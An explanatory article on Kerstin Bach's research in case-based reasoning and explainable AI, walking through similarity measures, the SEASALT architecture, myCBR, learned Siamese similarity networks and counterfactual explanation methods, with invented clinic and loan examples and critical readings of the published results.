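# Kerstin Bach's research on case-based reasoning and explainable AI

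## Kerstin Bach's work and how case-based reasoning solves problems

Kerstin Bach is a computer scientist at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) in Trondheim. She works mainly on case-based reasoning (CBR), a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program solves a new problem by retrieving similar past problems and reusing or adapting their solutions. Much of her research concerns health care decisions, such as how to manage back pain. She also works on explainable AI (XAI), which develops methods for giving people reasons for an AI system's outputs. The two interests are linked by the claim that a system is easier to understand, and therefore to trust, if it can show the past cases behind its advice.

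NTNU's page *Kerstin Bach* lists her as professor in the Department of Computer Science, director of the Norwegian Open AI Lab, research director of the NorwAI research centre and deputy head of the Data and Artificial Intelligence unit. In an interview when she took over the NorwAI post from Kjetil Nørvåg, NTNU's *Kerstin Bach new research director of NorwAI*, she explained that the lab is a hub where researchers meet and develop new projects with students and Norwegian partners, whereas NorwAI works on practical problems that industry brings to it. NorwAI has funding from the Research Council of Norway and from its partners until 2028.

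Bach began working on CBR in Germany. According to the University of Hildesheim, she was born in 1981, studied information management and information technology there from 2001 to 2007, and then stayed for a doctorate. She also worked in the CBR competence centre of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) in Kaiserslautern.

### The four steps

A case is a stored problem description together with its solution or outcome, and the case base is the collection of cases a system searches. Agnar Aamodt, later a frequent co-author of Bach's at NTNU, and Enric Plaza described CBR as a cycle of four steps: retrieve, reuse, revise and retain. *Case-Based Reasoning*, a 2009 overview that Bach co-wrote with Bergmann, Althoff and others, uses this cycle to describe what very different CBR systems have in common.

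An invented example shows the steps. A physiotherapy clinic keeps a case base of former patients. A new patient, aged 44, has poor sleep, a sore knee and back pain that she rates at 6 out of 10. In the retrieve step, the system compares her with the stored patients and returns the closest one, a man of 56 who rated his pain at 7, slept poorly and recovered with strength exercises and a daily walk. In the reuse step, the system turns his treatment into a proposal for her. It could copy the plan unchanged, but a rule about sore knees replaces the walk with swimming. A physiotherapist then revises the proposal, perhaps by cutting the number of exercises, and follows her progress. If her pain eases, the system retains her description, the corrected plan and the outcome in the case base for future searches.

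CBR systems usually learn through retention, but each new case gives them more to search, so researchers have built models that estimate which cases are worth keeping. The reuse step varies even more between systems. A program that only has to pick one of a few known answers can return the old solution unchanged. A program that plans or configures something must adapt old solutions, because there are more possible solutions than any case base could hold.

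The cycle depends on the assumption that similar problems have similar solutions. This can easily fail, for example when two patients match in age, pain and sleep but one has a fracture that nobody recorded. According to Bergmann and colleagues, a good similarity measure should rank one case above another only if the first case's solution is more useful for the given problem. The exact scores usually don't matter, because only their order decides which cases are retrieved. Whether the assumption holds therefore depends heavily on who designs the measure and what the case descriptions include.

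### Where the knowledge sits

Michael Richter, a German CBR researcher, divided the knowledge in a CBR system among four "containers". The vocabulary defines what a case can describe, which in the clinic example is age, pain, sleep and knee trouble. The similarity measures determine which patients count as similar. The adaptation rules change an old solution to suit a new problem, as the rule about knees did. The case base stores the past cases.

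One piece of knowledge can serve several containers. *Case-Based Reasoning in a Travel Medicine Application* (Bach, Reichle and Althoff, 2010) describes a system that gives travellers health advice and contains a tree of continents, regions and countries. The names in the tree are vocabulary, and their positions yield similarities because places on the same branch are close to each other. The tree also helps with adaptation. When a family asks about vaccinations for the Indonesian islands of Alor and Bali, the system can start from a stored case about Flores, another Indonesian island with a similar climate, and swap the names. A separate rule lets the system treat March and April alike because both fall in the rainy season.

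For similarity, most designers split the measure into two levels. A local similarity is a score from 0 to 1 for how alike two values of one feature are. The global similarity is the score for two whole cases, usually a weighted sum of the local similarities:

S(x, y) = Σ w_i · sim_i(x_i, y_i)

Here x is the new problem, y is a stored case, and x_i and y_i are their values for feature i. sim_i is the local measure for that feature, and w_i is the feature's weight. If the weights add up to 1, the global score also lies between 0 and 1.

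The invented patient can be compared with former patients on age, pain and sleep, with weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The local similarity for age falls evenly from 1 at equal ages to 0 at a gap of 60 years, and for pain it falls evenly from 1 at equal ratings to 0 at a gap of 10 points. For sleep, a small table gives 1 for a match and 0.2 for a mismatch. The man of 56 scores 1 − 12/60 = 0.8 on age, 1 − 1/10 = 0.9 on pain and 1 on sleep, so his weighted total is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.91. Another former patient was also 44, but he rated his pain at 2 and slept well. His local scores are 1, 0.6 and 0.2, and his total is 0.56.

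If the weights change to 0.8 for age and 0.1 each for pain and sleep, the 56-year-old man's score drops to 0.83, the other former patient's rises to 0.88, and the clinic's system proposes a different treatment, although no fact about any patient has changed. An expert has to supply the weights, or a program has to learn them from data, as in later work by Bach's group.

### The dissertation

Early CBR systems mostly relied on standard distance formulas. Once researchers began to see the similarity measure as domain-specific knowledge, somebody had to acquire it, along with the vocabulary, rules and cases. Researchers at DFKI (2012) listed this difficulty on their slides as the "knowledge acquisition bottleneck".

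Bach received her doctorate from Hildesheim in 2012 for her dissertation, *Knowledge Acquisition for Case-Based Reasoning Systems*. She dealt with problems that need several kinds of expertise, where much of the useful experience is free text in web forums and similar sites. She proposed SEASALT (Sharing Experience using an Agent-based System Architecture LayouT), a general design for extracting this experience, structuring it formally and distributing it over several case-based reasoning systems. Each system covers one topic, much as a human specialist does, and the systems combine their answers.

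Bach developed the design with Meike Reichle and with Klaus-Dieter Althoff, who directed the research group at Hildesheim. Reichle, Bach and Althoff (2011) explain the design in *Knowledge engineering within the application-independent architecture SEASALT*, using docQuery, the travel medicine system with the tree of countries, as their example. A traveller enters dates, destination, ages and planned activities, and docQuery composes a leaflet to take to the doctor. Their test question comes from a German family of four who want to dive off Alor and then drive around Bali between 8 and 20 March.

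The knowledge for the leaflet comes from a web forum where physicians, scientists and frequent travellers exchange experience. Programs called collector agents, each covering one topic, pick out the relevant posts. A human "knowledge engineer" (in practice several people) reviews the selection, corrects the agents' rules and turns useful posts into structured cases. These go to topic agents for geography, diseases, medicines, chronic illnesses, holiday activities, local health facilities and local safety. When a question comes in, a coordination agent feeds the output of one topic agent into the next. For a diving trip to Alor around Easter, the agents would first identify the island as part of Indonesia, then find that the trip falls at the end of the rainy season, when the malaria risk is higher, and finally look up drugs that prevent malaria.

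The division by topic lets a specialist maintain one small case base without mastering the rest. It also allows contradictions between case bases, which SEASALT tries to resolve with explicit constraints. The design only partly relieved the bottleneck, because software found and sorted the posts but people still wrote the cases. Reichle and colleagues were developing an "apprentice agent" to learn this task from the engineers' examples, and they expected it to reduce the workload significantly. Because the subject was medical, however, a person would still have to review everything it produced. Other agents maintained the case bases, while people maintained the similarity measures and adaptation knowledge by hand.

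### myCBR

During her dissertation, Bach also extended myCBR, an open-source tool for defining cases and similarity measures and running retrieval. Stahl and Roth-Berghofer (2008) had introduced the tool at DFKI in *Rapid Prototyping of CBR Applications with the Open Source Tool myCBR*, because writing a CBR application from scratch took so much time. Bach and Althoff (2012), in *Developing Case-Based Reasoning Applications Using myCBR 3*, present a version that its developers rewrote in Java. An engineer can build the model in its graphical interface and discuss it there with domain experts, and a software kit runs the finished model inside other programs.

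myCBR 3 can fill part of the similarity container automatically. An extension builds taxonomies, trees of concepts like the one of countries, from public data sources such as DBpedia, and assigns each level i of the tree the similarity 1 − 1/2^i. The root gets 0, the first level below it 0.5 and the second 0.75. Two values take the score of the lowest node that they share. In a tree that runs from the world through continents and countries to islands, Bali and Alor would meet at Indonesia and score 0.75, and Bali and a Thai island would meet at Asia and score 0.5. That is convenient, but the numbers come only from the shape of the tree. Whether Bali really resembles Alor in its health risks is a question for an expert.

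Rules were harder to add. Bach and Althoff compared three free rule engines, found that all had limitations when used with myCBR, and connected the most capable one, Drools. Their adaptation procedure looks up the value to replace in its taxonomy, collects its siblings, removes placeholders and values that conflict with the user's wishes, and inserts the most similar remaining value. Because this can take a lot of computing time, it runs only on the top 5, 10 or 20 retrieved cases.

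Bach and Althoff list seven applications of the tool, about half of them the work of bachelor's and master's students:

| Application | Task | Attributes | Symbolic values | Rules | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CookIIS | Decision support (recipes) | 21 | 1,482 | 178 completion rules, adaptation | 1,489 |
| EatSmart | Decision support (diet plans) | 13 | 1,323 | None | 272 |
| myCamera | Decision support (cameras) | 15 | 38 | None | 624 |
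| FinancialDS | Decision support | 21 | 140 | 4 completion rules | 70 |
| PC-Config | Configuration | 45 | 116 | Fixed constraints | 488 |
| Service Cases | Diagnosis | 31 | 445 | None | 924 |
| docQuery | Decision support, composing information | 65 | 1,081 | None | 1,061 |

Completion rules only fill in missing details, such as the type of a meal from its ingredients. CookIIS is the only application in the list with adaptation rules, which fits Bergmann and colleagues' remark that most practical systems avoid extensive adaptation because the knowledge it requires is so laborious to acquire. In practice, much of the reasoning in these systems is therefore retrieval, and the results depend mostly on the similarity measure.

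At NTNU, myCBR gained a REST API, which lets other programs send it requests over the web. Bach, Mathisen and Jaiswal (2019) presented the API at a CBR workshop in *Demonstrating the myCBR Rest API*. An early project description on GitHub lists complete retrieval as the goal, but at that time programs could only request the model's concepts, its case bases and the content of a case. Work on the code began in July 2018, and it was still receiving changes in January 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms' *mycbr-rest*. In *On the Explanation of Similarity for Developing and Deploying CBR Systems* (2021), Bach and Mork used and extended myCBR again to explain similarity scores to the people who build and use a system.

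### The CBR conference and its turn to explanation

The field's main meeting is the International Conference on Case-Based Reasoning (ICCBR). The University of Hildesheim's *Veröffentlichungen*, a list of Bach's early publications, lists her contributions to ICCBR workshops from 2007 and to the main programme in 2009, where she contributed a method for filling gaps in incomplete cases. The preface to the *ICCBR 2009 WS Proceedings* singles her out for thanks among the workshop organisers. After the 2017 conference in Trondheim, she wrote the conference report for *AI Magazine* with David Aha, Odd Erik Gundersen and Jean Lieber.

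Bach and Cindy Marling of Ohio University edited *Case-Based Reasoning Research and Development* (2019), the proceedings of the 2019 conference in Otzenhausen, Germany. That year's theme was explainable AI. In *The 27th International Conference on Case-Based Reasoning*, Althoff, Bach and colleagues (2019) report that about 70 researchers attended and call explanation a core aspect of CBR "since its very beginning". Belén Díaz Agudo, one of the invited speakers, argued that remembered cases could also help explain systems that use other AI techniques.

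Bach then wrote the prefaces to the 2022 and 2023 volumes of the conference's doctoral consortium, where PhD candidates discuss their plans with senior researchers. She wrote the first with Stelios Kapetanakis and the second alone. The 2022 consortium received 16 submissions and accepted ten students. Bach and Kapetanakis (2022), in *ICCBR Doctoral Consortium 2022*, saw a clear trend towards XAI methods and counted six of the ten as working on explainable CBR (XCBR), which covers CBR systems that explain their own results or those of another model. Ten students are too few to represent the field, and the six projects varied considerably. Eoin Delaney used cases to explain black-box models, whose reasons cannot be read from their workings, with applications in agriculture. Greta Warren studied counterfactuals, which are altered inputs for which a model would decide differently. Michael Clemens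 wanted to measure how well creative software explains itself to the artists who use it. In his first experiment, musicians liked the idea of a CBR assistant for vocal effects but acted against the settings it recommended.

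## How similar cases are found and how the ranking is explained

The invented clinic's weighted sum needed a local measure and a weight for each feature. Experts can supply both, but they have little time and often find it hard to express what they know as numbers. Most CBR projects collect data early on, and Bach's group has developed several ways to derive the numbers from it. The methods range from fitting one curve per feature to training a neural network that replaces the weighted sum.

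### Local similarity from the spread of the data

Verma, Bach and Mork (2019), in *Similarity Measure Development for Case-Based Reasoning*, model similarity one feature at a time. They assume that similarity falls along a polynomial curve as two numerical values move apart, so the engineer only has to choose its steepness. This choice is based on the range, which is the distance between the smallest and largest values, and the interquartile range, which is the width of the interval that holds the middle half of the values. The engineer chooses the curve so that similarity is about 0.30 at a distance of one interquartile range and about 0 at the full range.

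One example is the curve sim(d) = (1 − d/range)^a, where d is the distance between two values and a sets the steepness. If the range is 1 and the interquartile range is 0.4, a score of 0.30 at a distance of 0.4 requires 0.6^a = 0.30, so a is about 2.4. Two values 0.1 apart then score 0.78. If the interquartile range were only 0.2, a would be about 5.4 and the same two values would score 0.57. The same distance therefore lowers the score more when the middle half of the data is closer together.

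Categories have no numeric distance between them, so the engineer enters their similarities in a table. Verma and colleagues used a public dataset that sorts 403 learners into four levels of knowledge, from very low to high. Their table gives neighbouring levels a similarity of 0.5, levels two steps apart 0.25 and the two extremes 0. If the categories have no order, every mismatch can score 0.

The figure of 0.30 comes from trial rather than theory. A year earlier, in *Modelling Similarity for Comparing Physical Activity Profiles*, Verma, Bach and Mork had tried several values, found that 0.30 suited their data best and left experts free to adjust the curve. The data came from HUNT4, a large Norwegian health study whose participants wore motion sensors on the thigh and lower back. Each of the 4,628 cases recorded how many minutes one person spent lying, sitting, standing, walking, running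 and cycling over six days.

To test the curves, Verma and colleagues retrieved the 20 people most similar to each test person and measured the relative difference between their minutes and that person's. They ran the same test with k-nearest neighbours (k-NN), a standard method that finds the closest examples with a general distance formula. The CBR system had a clearly lower total error, and its error fell steadily as the case base grew. Its advantage came from running and cycling, while k-NN was more accurate for lying, sitting and standing.

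k-NN may have done worse because a distance formula applied to raw minutes mostly compares sitting time. Over the six days, the average participant sat for 3,323 minutes and ran for 7, and Verma and colleagues do not mention rescaling the minutes for k-NN. The error measure also favoured the CBR system, since a gap of seven minutes is an error of 100% for a seven-minute run and almost nothing for sitting. k-NN also works by retrieving similar cases. The experiment is therefore decent evidence for giving each feature its own curve, but it does little to show that CBR beats other kinds of AI.

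### Weights from data

Once the local curves are set, each feature still needs a weight that determines how much it counts. Jaiswal and Bach (2019), in *A Data-Driven Approach for Determining Weights in Global Similarity Functions*, derive these weights for problems where every stored case has a known class, such as patients with and without diabetes. Their paper appeared in the conference volume that Bach and Marling edited.

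The method starts from six standard statistics, each of which scores how well a feature separates the classes. Under each statistic, the program ranks the features and gives the most relevant one the highest rank. It then adds up each feature's ranks and stretches the sums onto a scale from 1 to N, the number of features:

weight(f) = (N − 1) · (R(f) − R_min) / (R_max − R_min) + 1

R(f) is the rank sum of feature f, and R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rank sums. If pain, sleep and age in the invented clinic have rank sums of 18, 10 and 8, their weights are 3, 1.4 and 1, or roughly 0.56, 0.26 and 0.19 of the total. The formula always gives the top feature N times the weight of the bottom one, whatever the real difference between them. Even a useless feature therefore gets some weight, unless the engineer restricts each statistic to its top 50% or 75% of features.

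Jaiswal and Bach tested the weights on four public datasets about car ratings, diabetes, tic-tac-toe endgames and zoo animals. The derived weights generally did better than equal weights. A CBR engineer's hand-built measures did better still on three datasets, but worse on the zoo data. The engineer had set the local measures as well as the weights, so it is unclear how much of the lead came from the weights. None of the six statistics did consistently well on its own, which supports combining them. Jaiswal and Bach recommend using the method early in a project, when no expert knowledge is available yet and the team needs something to show the experts.

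Other models can also supply this information. In *Using Automated Feature Selection for Building Case-Based Reasoning Systems*, Verma, Bach and Mork trained XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, on patients' reports about low back pain from the selfBACK project. They then built CBR systems based on the importance that the trained models assigned to each feature.

Weights derived from data can go out of date. Each time the clinic retains a new case, its case base changes slightly, but the weights still reflect its earlier patients. In *Automatic Adjusting Global Similarity Measures in Learning CBR Systems*, Ottersen and Bach (2024) propose measures that detect this drift, so that the system recalculates the weights only when it needs to. They compared this strategy with never updating and always updating in experiments on public datasets, and found that it detected the drift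 well. However, a physiotherapist who enters the same patient again after an update may get a different closest case, and would need to know that the weights had changed.

### Learning the whole measure

A weighted sum compares each feature only with itself and adds up the results, so it misses features that matter in combination. Mathisen, Aamodt and colleagues (2020), in *Learning similarity measures from data*, drop this restriction. The team, which included Bach and Helge Langseth, describes any similarity measure as

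S(x, y) = C(G(x), G(y))

The function G turns each case into an embedding, a list of numbers that should keep the information needed for the comparison. The function C compares two embeddings and returns their similarity. People can design each function or let a program learn it, which gives four types of similarity measure.

In type 1, people design both functions, as in an ordinary weighted sum. In type 2, they design G and the program learns C. Thomas Gabel and Eicke Godehardt built a type 2 measure in which G leaves the cases unchanged and C is a neural network that takes both cases together as input. In type 3, the program learns G, while C is a fixed formula such as the distance between the embeddings. The best-known examples are Siamese networks, which process the two cases with identical copies of one network. Chopra and colleagues used one to check whether two photographs show the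 same face. In type 4, the program learns both functions. Mathisen and colleagues found very few examples of this type and designed a new one, the extended Siamese network.

Their network also processes both cases with identical copies of G. The first layer of C then takes the absolute difference between the two embeddings, number by number, and further layers learn to turn these differences into a score. Because |a − b| equals |b − a|, the order of the cases does not affect the score. This symmetry shortens training because the network needs to see each pair in only one order, while Gabel and Godehardt's network has to train on both. For a hundred cases, that means 4,950 pairs instead of 9,900.

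During training, the program minimises a loss with three parts:

L = α · L_s(x, y) + (1 − α)/2 · (L_c(x) + L_c(y))

L_s is the gap between the predicted similarity and the true one, which is 1 if the two cases belong to the same class and 0 if they do not. The two L_c terms measure how badly G classifies each case on its own. α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight goes to similarity and how much to classification. Mathisen and colleagues tried 100 values on a single dataset, balance, and used the best one, 0.15, throughout, which puts most of the weight on classification.

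Two cases count as similar here if they are in the same class, which is a cruder measure than the clinic would need. If each exercise plan were its own class, two patients with slightly different plans would count as just as dissimilar as two patients of whom only one needed surgery. Mathisen and colleagues also left out the datasets with numerical outcomes that Gabel and Godehardt had used, which reduced the collection from 19 datasets to 14.

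They ran five-fold cross-validation five times on each of the 14 public datasets. Each time, they split the data into five parts, held out each part in turn and searched the other four for the closest match to every held-out case. The loss in the table below is the share of held-out cases whose closest match belonged to another class, averaged over all datasets. An epoch is one pass through the training data. The classifier-based network is a second design by the same team, in which G learns only to classify single cases and C is a fixed distance measure.

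| Measure | G | C | Loss, 200 epochs | Loss, 2,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended Siamese network | Learned | Learned | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Chopra and colleagues' Siamese network | Learned | Designed | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Classifier-based network | Learned | Designed | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Gabel and Godehardt's network | None | Learned | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Weighted sum, uniform weights | None | Designed | 0.28 | 0.28 |
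| Weighted sum, local curves fitted to data | None | Partly fitted | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The extended network had the lowest average loss both times, but the gap nearly closed with more training. Its lead also depends heavily on one dataset, abbreviated as "who" in the paper, where its loss after 2,000 epochs was 0.30, against 0.43 for the classifier-based network. Without that dataset, both networks average about 0.17. The extended network's main advantages are therefore that it learns quickly and that it works on some datasets where a fixed distance fails.

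The gap between the trained networks and the weighted sums is much wider, but the weighted sums in this test were weak baselines. Mathisen and colleagues weighted every feature equally and did not include a measure tuned by an expert. An expert-tuned measure would have been the most informative comparison, since hand-built measures had beaten data-derived weights on three of Jaiswal and Bach's four datasets. Both papers use three of those four datasets (cars, diabetes and tic-tac-toe), but the two teams scored their results differently, so the figures cannot settle whether the trained networks outperform hand-built measures.

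The poor result for local curves fitted to data, in the last row of the table, again comes from a single dataset. On the balance dataset, the fitted curves matched 81% of the held-out cases to a case of the wrong class after 200 epochs, against 42% for the uniform measure. Without that dataset, the average loss is 0.26 for the fitted curves and 0.27 for the uniform measure. On tic-tac-toe, the fitted curves had a loss of 0.07, against 0.32 for the uniform measure. The curves also followed a related method by Abdel-Aziz and colleagues, so this comparison did not directly test the 0.30 rule.

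*Using similarity learning to enable decision support in aquaculture* (2021), Mathisen's doctoral thesis, applies the extended network to Norwegian fish farms. As farms move to more exposed waters, managers have to judge whether the weather allows jobs such as lifting equipment with a boat's crane. Staff at three sites filed 708 daily reports on which operations were possible, and the system predicted failures from the most similar past report. The closest case had the correct outcome in about 90% of tests, compared with about 86% for a rival method. However, 88% of the original reports recorded no failure, so a high overall score is a poor measure of how many failures the system would catch.

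In the fish farm study, the network did best with a high α, and the team set it to 1, which removes the classification terms entirely. A value tuned on one dataset does not necessarily suit another, so anyone who builds a new system would have to tune α again.

### What a similarity score explains

CBR has a reputation as an "open box" because users can inspect the past cases behind a result. Bach and Mork qualify this in *On the Explanation of Similarity for Developing and Deploying CBR Systems*. They call the similarity score that usually accompanies a retrieved case a "shallow explanation", because it ranks the case without showing which features determined its rank. They noticed the problem while developing health applications with public health researchers, who had to check the similarity measures but could not see well enough how they worked.

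Bach and Mork therefore break the score down. For every retrieved case, they draw three bar charts with one bar per feature, showing the local similarities, the weights, and the weighted similarities, which are the products of the two. In the clinic example, the 56-year-old man's score of 0.91 would split into 0.16 for age, 0.45 for pain and 0.30 for sleep.

Their example uses public records of 768 women of Pima heritage, some of whom had diabetes. No single measurement separates the two groups well, so the ranking depends on how the system combines them. For one query, the second and third most similar cases have close scores, 0.62 and 0.60, but the charts show that they resemble the query in different ways. The second case matches mainly on glucose, while the third gets less of its score from glucose and more from body mass index. A doctor who considers glucose decisive would rely more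 on the second case, or ask the engineer to raise the weight of glucose.

This makes such a system more transparent to the people who build it, because they can trace a strange ranking to a particular curve or weight. But Bach and Mork report no user test, so they offer no evidence that the charts help experts find mistakes or that patients would understand them.

In 2022, Marín-Veites and Bach applied similar visualisations to SupportPrim, a CBR system for managing muscle and joint pain. They changed the weights in the global measure and compared the effects on retrieval, which lets a developer see how much a ranking depends on the chosen weights. They argue that suitable explanations make people more likely to adopt the system, which is plausible, though comparing rankings cannot establish it.

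Gates, Leake and Wilkerson at Indiana University asked people how good, convincing and trustworthy they found case-based explanations. Participants responded well to the cases, and somewhat better when they also had information that helped them compare the cases. This supports the idea behind the charts, but the study measured how people perceive explanations, and people can be convinced by a case that is a poor match.

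The charts work for any weighted sum, including one with curves and weights derived from data, but not for the extended Siamese network, which has no local similarities or feature weights to draw. G mixes all the features into an embedding whose numbers have no obvious meaning, and C mixes those numbers again. Mathisen's thesis argues that showing a manager the most similar past situation still provides an "indirect explanation" and strengthens confidence in the system. The manager can read the old report and judge whether it fits. But if it looks like a poor match, nobody can easily tell whether the network has found a pattern that people overlook or has made a mistake.

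Mathisen and colleagues recognised this gap and proposed finding out what a learned measure encodes by changing a query's features step by step and recording when its closest case switches to another class. Repeating this for many queries and features would trace a boundary around each class.

Applied to the clinic's weighted sum, such a probe would find the point where the closest match changes. With the original weights, the closest match for the 44-year-old patient is the man of 56. If her pain rating fell from 6 while her age and sleep stayed the same, he would remain the closest match until the rating dropped below 2.5, when the other former patient would replace him. A few lines of algebra give this answer for a weighted sum, but a program has to search for it in a neural network, and with dozens of features the boundary has too many dimensions for anyone to view at once. Mathisen and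 colleagues left the idea for future work. A single switching point is much easier to understand than the whole boundary, and it is close to a counterfactual, which researchers also use to explain models that contain no cases.

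## Using cases to explain other models' decisions

A neural network, unlike a weighted sum, has no feature weights to read, so researchers often add an explanation after the model has made its decision. *Post-hoc XAI Methods* (Bayrak, 2024) distinguishes interpretable models from explainable ones. A model is interpretable if people can see and understand its inner logic, as they can with a small decision tree. It is explainable if its behaviour can be described in a form that people understand, usually with the help of a second program. Researchers call these added descriptions post-hoc explanations. The main risk is that an explanation may not match what the model did.

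Betül Bayrak has written most of the group's papers on this subject, usually with Bach. She received her doctorate from NTNU in 2025 for a dissertation on counterfactual explanations and their evaluation, and then became a postdoctoral researcher at NorwAI, according to ELLIIT's *Focus Period Halmstad University 2026*.

Explainable CBR (XCBR) covers both situations, and Schoenborn, Weber, Aha, Cassens and Althoff classify it as a subfield of XAI in their 2021 survey. In *When to Explain?*, Bayrak and Bach (2023) sort explanation methods in a similar way to that survey. Model-dependent methods use the internal structure of one kind of model, while model-agnostic methods work with any model. Bayrak and Bach build model-agnostic methods whose explanations are also instance-based, meaning they consist of examples rather than the rules, charts or feature scores that other methods produce.

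### Explaining only uncertain decisions

People rarely need a reason for an ordinary result. In Bayrak and Bach's example, a program diagnoses obesity from height, weight, age and activity. A patient far from obesity needs no explanation, but one close to it should learn where the risk comes from. *When to Explain?* therefore looks for places near a decision boundary, where examples of different classes lie close together.

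The program gives each stored sample s a radius:

r(s) = min(mean distance from s to its k nearest neighbours, average of these means over all samples)

It sets k to the number of neighbours with which a k-NN classifier predicts the data best. The second term caps the radius, which would otherwise be huge for a sample far from all others and match it with irrelevant examples. For each sample of the other class within the radius, the program stores s and that counterfactual together as one case.

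Suppose that k is 3 and that the three loan applicants most similar to an approved applicant lie at distances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, which average 0.4. If the bank declined the applicant at 0.3, that applicant would form a pair with the approved one because 0.3 is below the mean, but a declined applicant at 0.7 would be too far away.

The black-box model first makes its prediction for a new input. The CBR system then uses the local curves of Verma and colleagues to retrieve the four most similar pairs above a similarity threshold, and gives no explanation if no pair is similar enough. In one example with two features, the user reads that all four closest samples share the predicted class, but that decisions change in similar cases when the first feature rises by 0.14 and the second falls by 0.05. A bar chart shows the same differences for each counterfactual, with bars pointing up for increases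 and down for decreases.

Bayrak and Bach tried the rule on 1,000 artificial samples generated with both mixed and separate regions. Although the rule is meant to single out uncertain cases, it placed 502 samples, about half, in the area that needs explanation and produced 8,350 pairs. On a real dataset about forest fires in Algeria, it selected 137 of 243 samples.

The number of pairs is hard to reconcile with the published rule. The best k was 4, and at most three samples can lie closer to a given sample than the mean distance to its four nearest neighbours. The 502 samples should therefore have yielded at most 1,506 pairs, so the program must have differed from its description.

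Bayrak and Bach list five criteria for a good explanation:

- **Trustworthy:** it accurately reflects why the model made the decision.
- **Understandable:** its form and content suit the audience.
- **Informative:** it gives the audience the right arguments.
- **Sufficient:** it conveys the main reasons, even if it is incomplete.
- **Unbiased:** it contains no discriminatory or biased data.

The first criterion is the hardest for this method to meet. The classes in the stored pairs come from the dataset, and the program runs the black-box model only on the new input. It never checks whether a rise of 0.14 and a fall of 0.05 would change the model's decision. In the artificial test the model was 97.5% accurate, so its decisions mostly agreed with the stored classes. With a less accurate model, the text could describe a boundary in the data that the model does not share.

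### A twin for the black-box model

Eoin Kenny and Mark Keane had earlier worked on twin systems, which pair a black-box model with a CBR system that uses cases to explain the model's outputs. They studied how to weight the features so that the retrieved cases fit the model. In *A Twin XCBR System Using Supportive and Contrastive Explanations* (2023), Bayrak and Bach build a twin with a separate agent for each class, each with its own case base and similarity measure.

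The weights come from SHAP values, which divide a model's prediction among the input features according to their contribution. Bayrak and Bach calculate them separately for each class, so income might count more for the agent that holds approved loans than for the one that holds declined loans. Experts can adjust the weights, the local measures or the data.

After the model classifies a new input, every agent returns its most similar cases, and the case with the highest score is selected. The user is shown this case as a supportive example if its class matches the model's prediction, and as a contrastive example otherwise. The user also sees the features, sorted by importance and difference, and a confidence score, which is the selected case's similarity.

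Suppose that a model declines a loan. The closest declined applicant scores 0.88 and the closest approved applicant scores 0.93. The user sees the approved applicant as a contrastive case, with a confidence of 0.93, because that score is higher. This confidence is not the probability that the model is right, since it belongs to a case with the opposite outcome. The two scores also come from measures with different weights, so a small gap between them may mean little.

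Bayrak and Bach expect a good twin to support the model about as often as the model is right. They measure this with a score called rigidity, where lower is better:

rigidity = |1 − support / accuracy|

The researchers tested the twin on a depression questionnaire for Mexican students, on back pain patients' use of the selfBACK app and on wine quality, with a neural network as the black-box model each time. In the table below, support is the share of predictions that receive a supportive case. The last column is a minimum, calculated from the other figures by assuming that every unsupported prediction was wrong.

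| Dataset | Test cases | Model's accuracy | Supported predictions | Rigidity | Wrong predictions with a supportive case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 21 | 0.24 | 10 | 0.98 | At least 5 |
| App use | 69 | 0.58 | 48 | 0.20 | At least 8 |
| Wine | 1,950 | 0.77 | 1,930 | 0.22 | At least about 430 |

The rigidity figure for the wine data is as published, but the formula gives about 0.29. More importantly, rigidity compares two totals and does not measure which predictions the twin supports. A twin that supported 58% of the app predictions at random would get a perfect score. Bayrak and Bach do not report the model's accuracy separately for supported and contested predictions, so readers cannot tell whether a supportive case is a reason to trust the model. On the wine data, users would see a supportive case for 99% of predictions, which would rarely help them spot the model's mistakes.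 Bayrak and Bach noticed that the twin and the network behaved too much alike on this data and left the problem for future work.

On the depression data, the network classified about 5 of 21 students correctly, which is worse than guessing among three classes. A CBR system on its own reached an accuracy of 0.52 once it had a feature that counted how many answers matched those expected from a depressed person. With so few students this is weak evidence, but it suggests that clinics would sometimes do better to use the CBR system directly. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues more generally that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes.

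### PertCF and the search for a smaller change

Both methods depend on existing examples, and there may not be a suitable one. A nearest unlike neighbour is the most similar known example of a different class. Keane and Barry Smyth defined a good counterfactual as a nearest unlike neighbour that differs from the case being explained in at most two features. They found few of these in 20 public datasets and proposed constructing artificial ones. In *When to Explain?*, Bayrak and Bach had written that artificial examples are open to dispute when they might affect people, but their next method constructs such examples.

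*PertCF* (2023), also by Bayrak and Bach, starts from the nearest unlike neighbour and looks for a smaller change that still alters the decision. For each numerical feature f, the program computes

p_f = s_f + shap_f · (t_f − s_f)

Here s is the starting point, t is the target and p is the new candidate. At first, s is the input and t is its nearest unlike neighbour. The term shap_f is the feature's average SHAP value for the target class, so features that matter more for that class change more.

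In an invented example, a model declines a loan to an applicant who earns 2,000 a month. The nearest approved applicant earns 3,000, and income has a weight of 0.5, so the first candidate earns 2,000 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 2,500. If the model approves this candidate, the program next tries 2,250, which is closer to the original applicant, and if the model declines it, the program tries 2,750, which is closer to the approved applicant.

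The search ends after a set number of rounds or when two successive candidates are close enough. The maximum gap is the distance between the input and its neighbour divided by a coefficient. With a coefficient of 5, the maximum here is 200. If the model approves 2,500 but declines 2,250, the next candidate is 2,375. This is within 200 of 2,250, so the search stops there if the model approves. The applicant learns that an income of 2,375 would have been enough, although the true threshold could be anywhere between 2,250 and 2,375.

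A category cannot move partway towards another, so the program switches to the neighbour's category if the two have a similarity below 0.5, and otherwise leaves the value alone. On Bayrak's code page, *PertCF*, an expert gives car and furniture loans a similarity of 0.7, and car and education loans 0.2. A car loan would thus stay a car loan if the neighbour had borrowed for furniture, but would become an education loan if the neighbour had borrowed for education.

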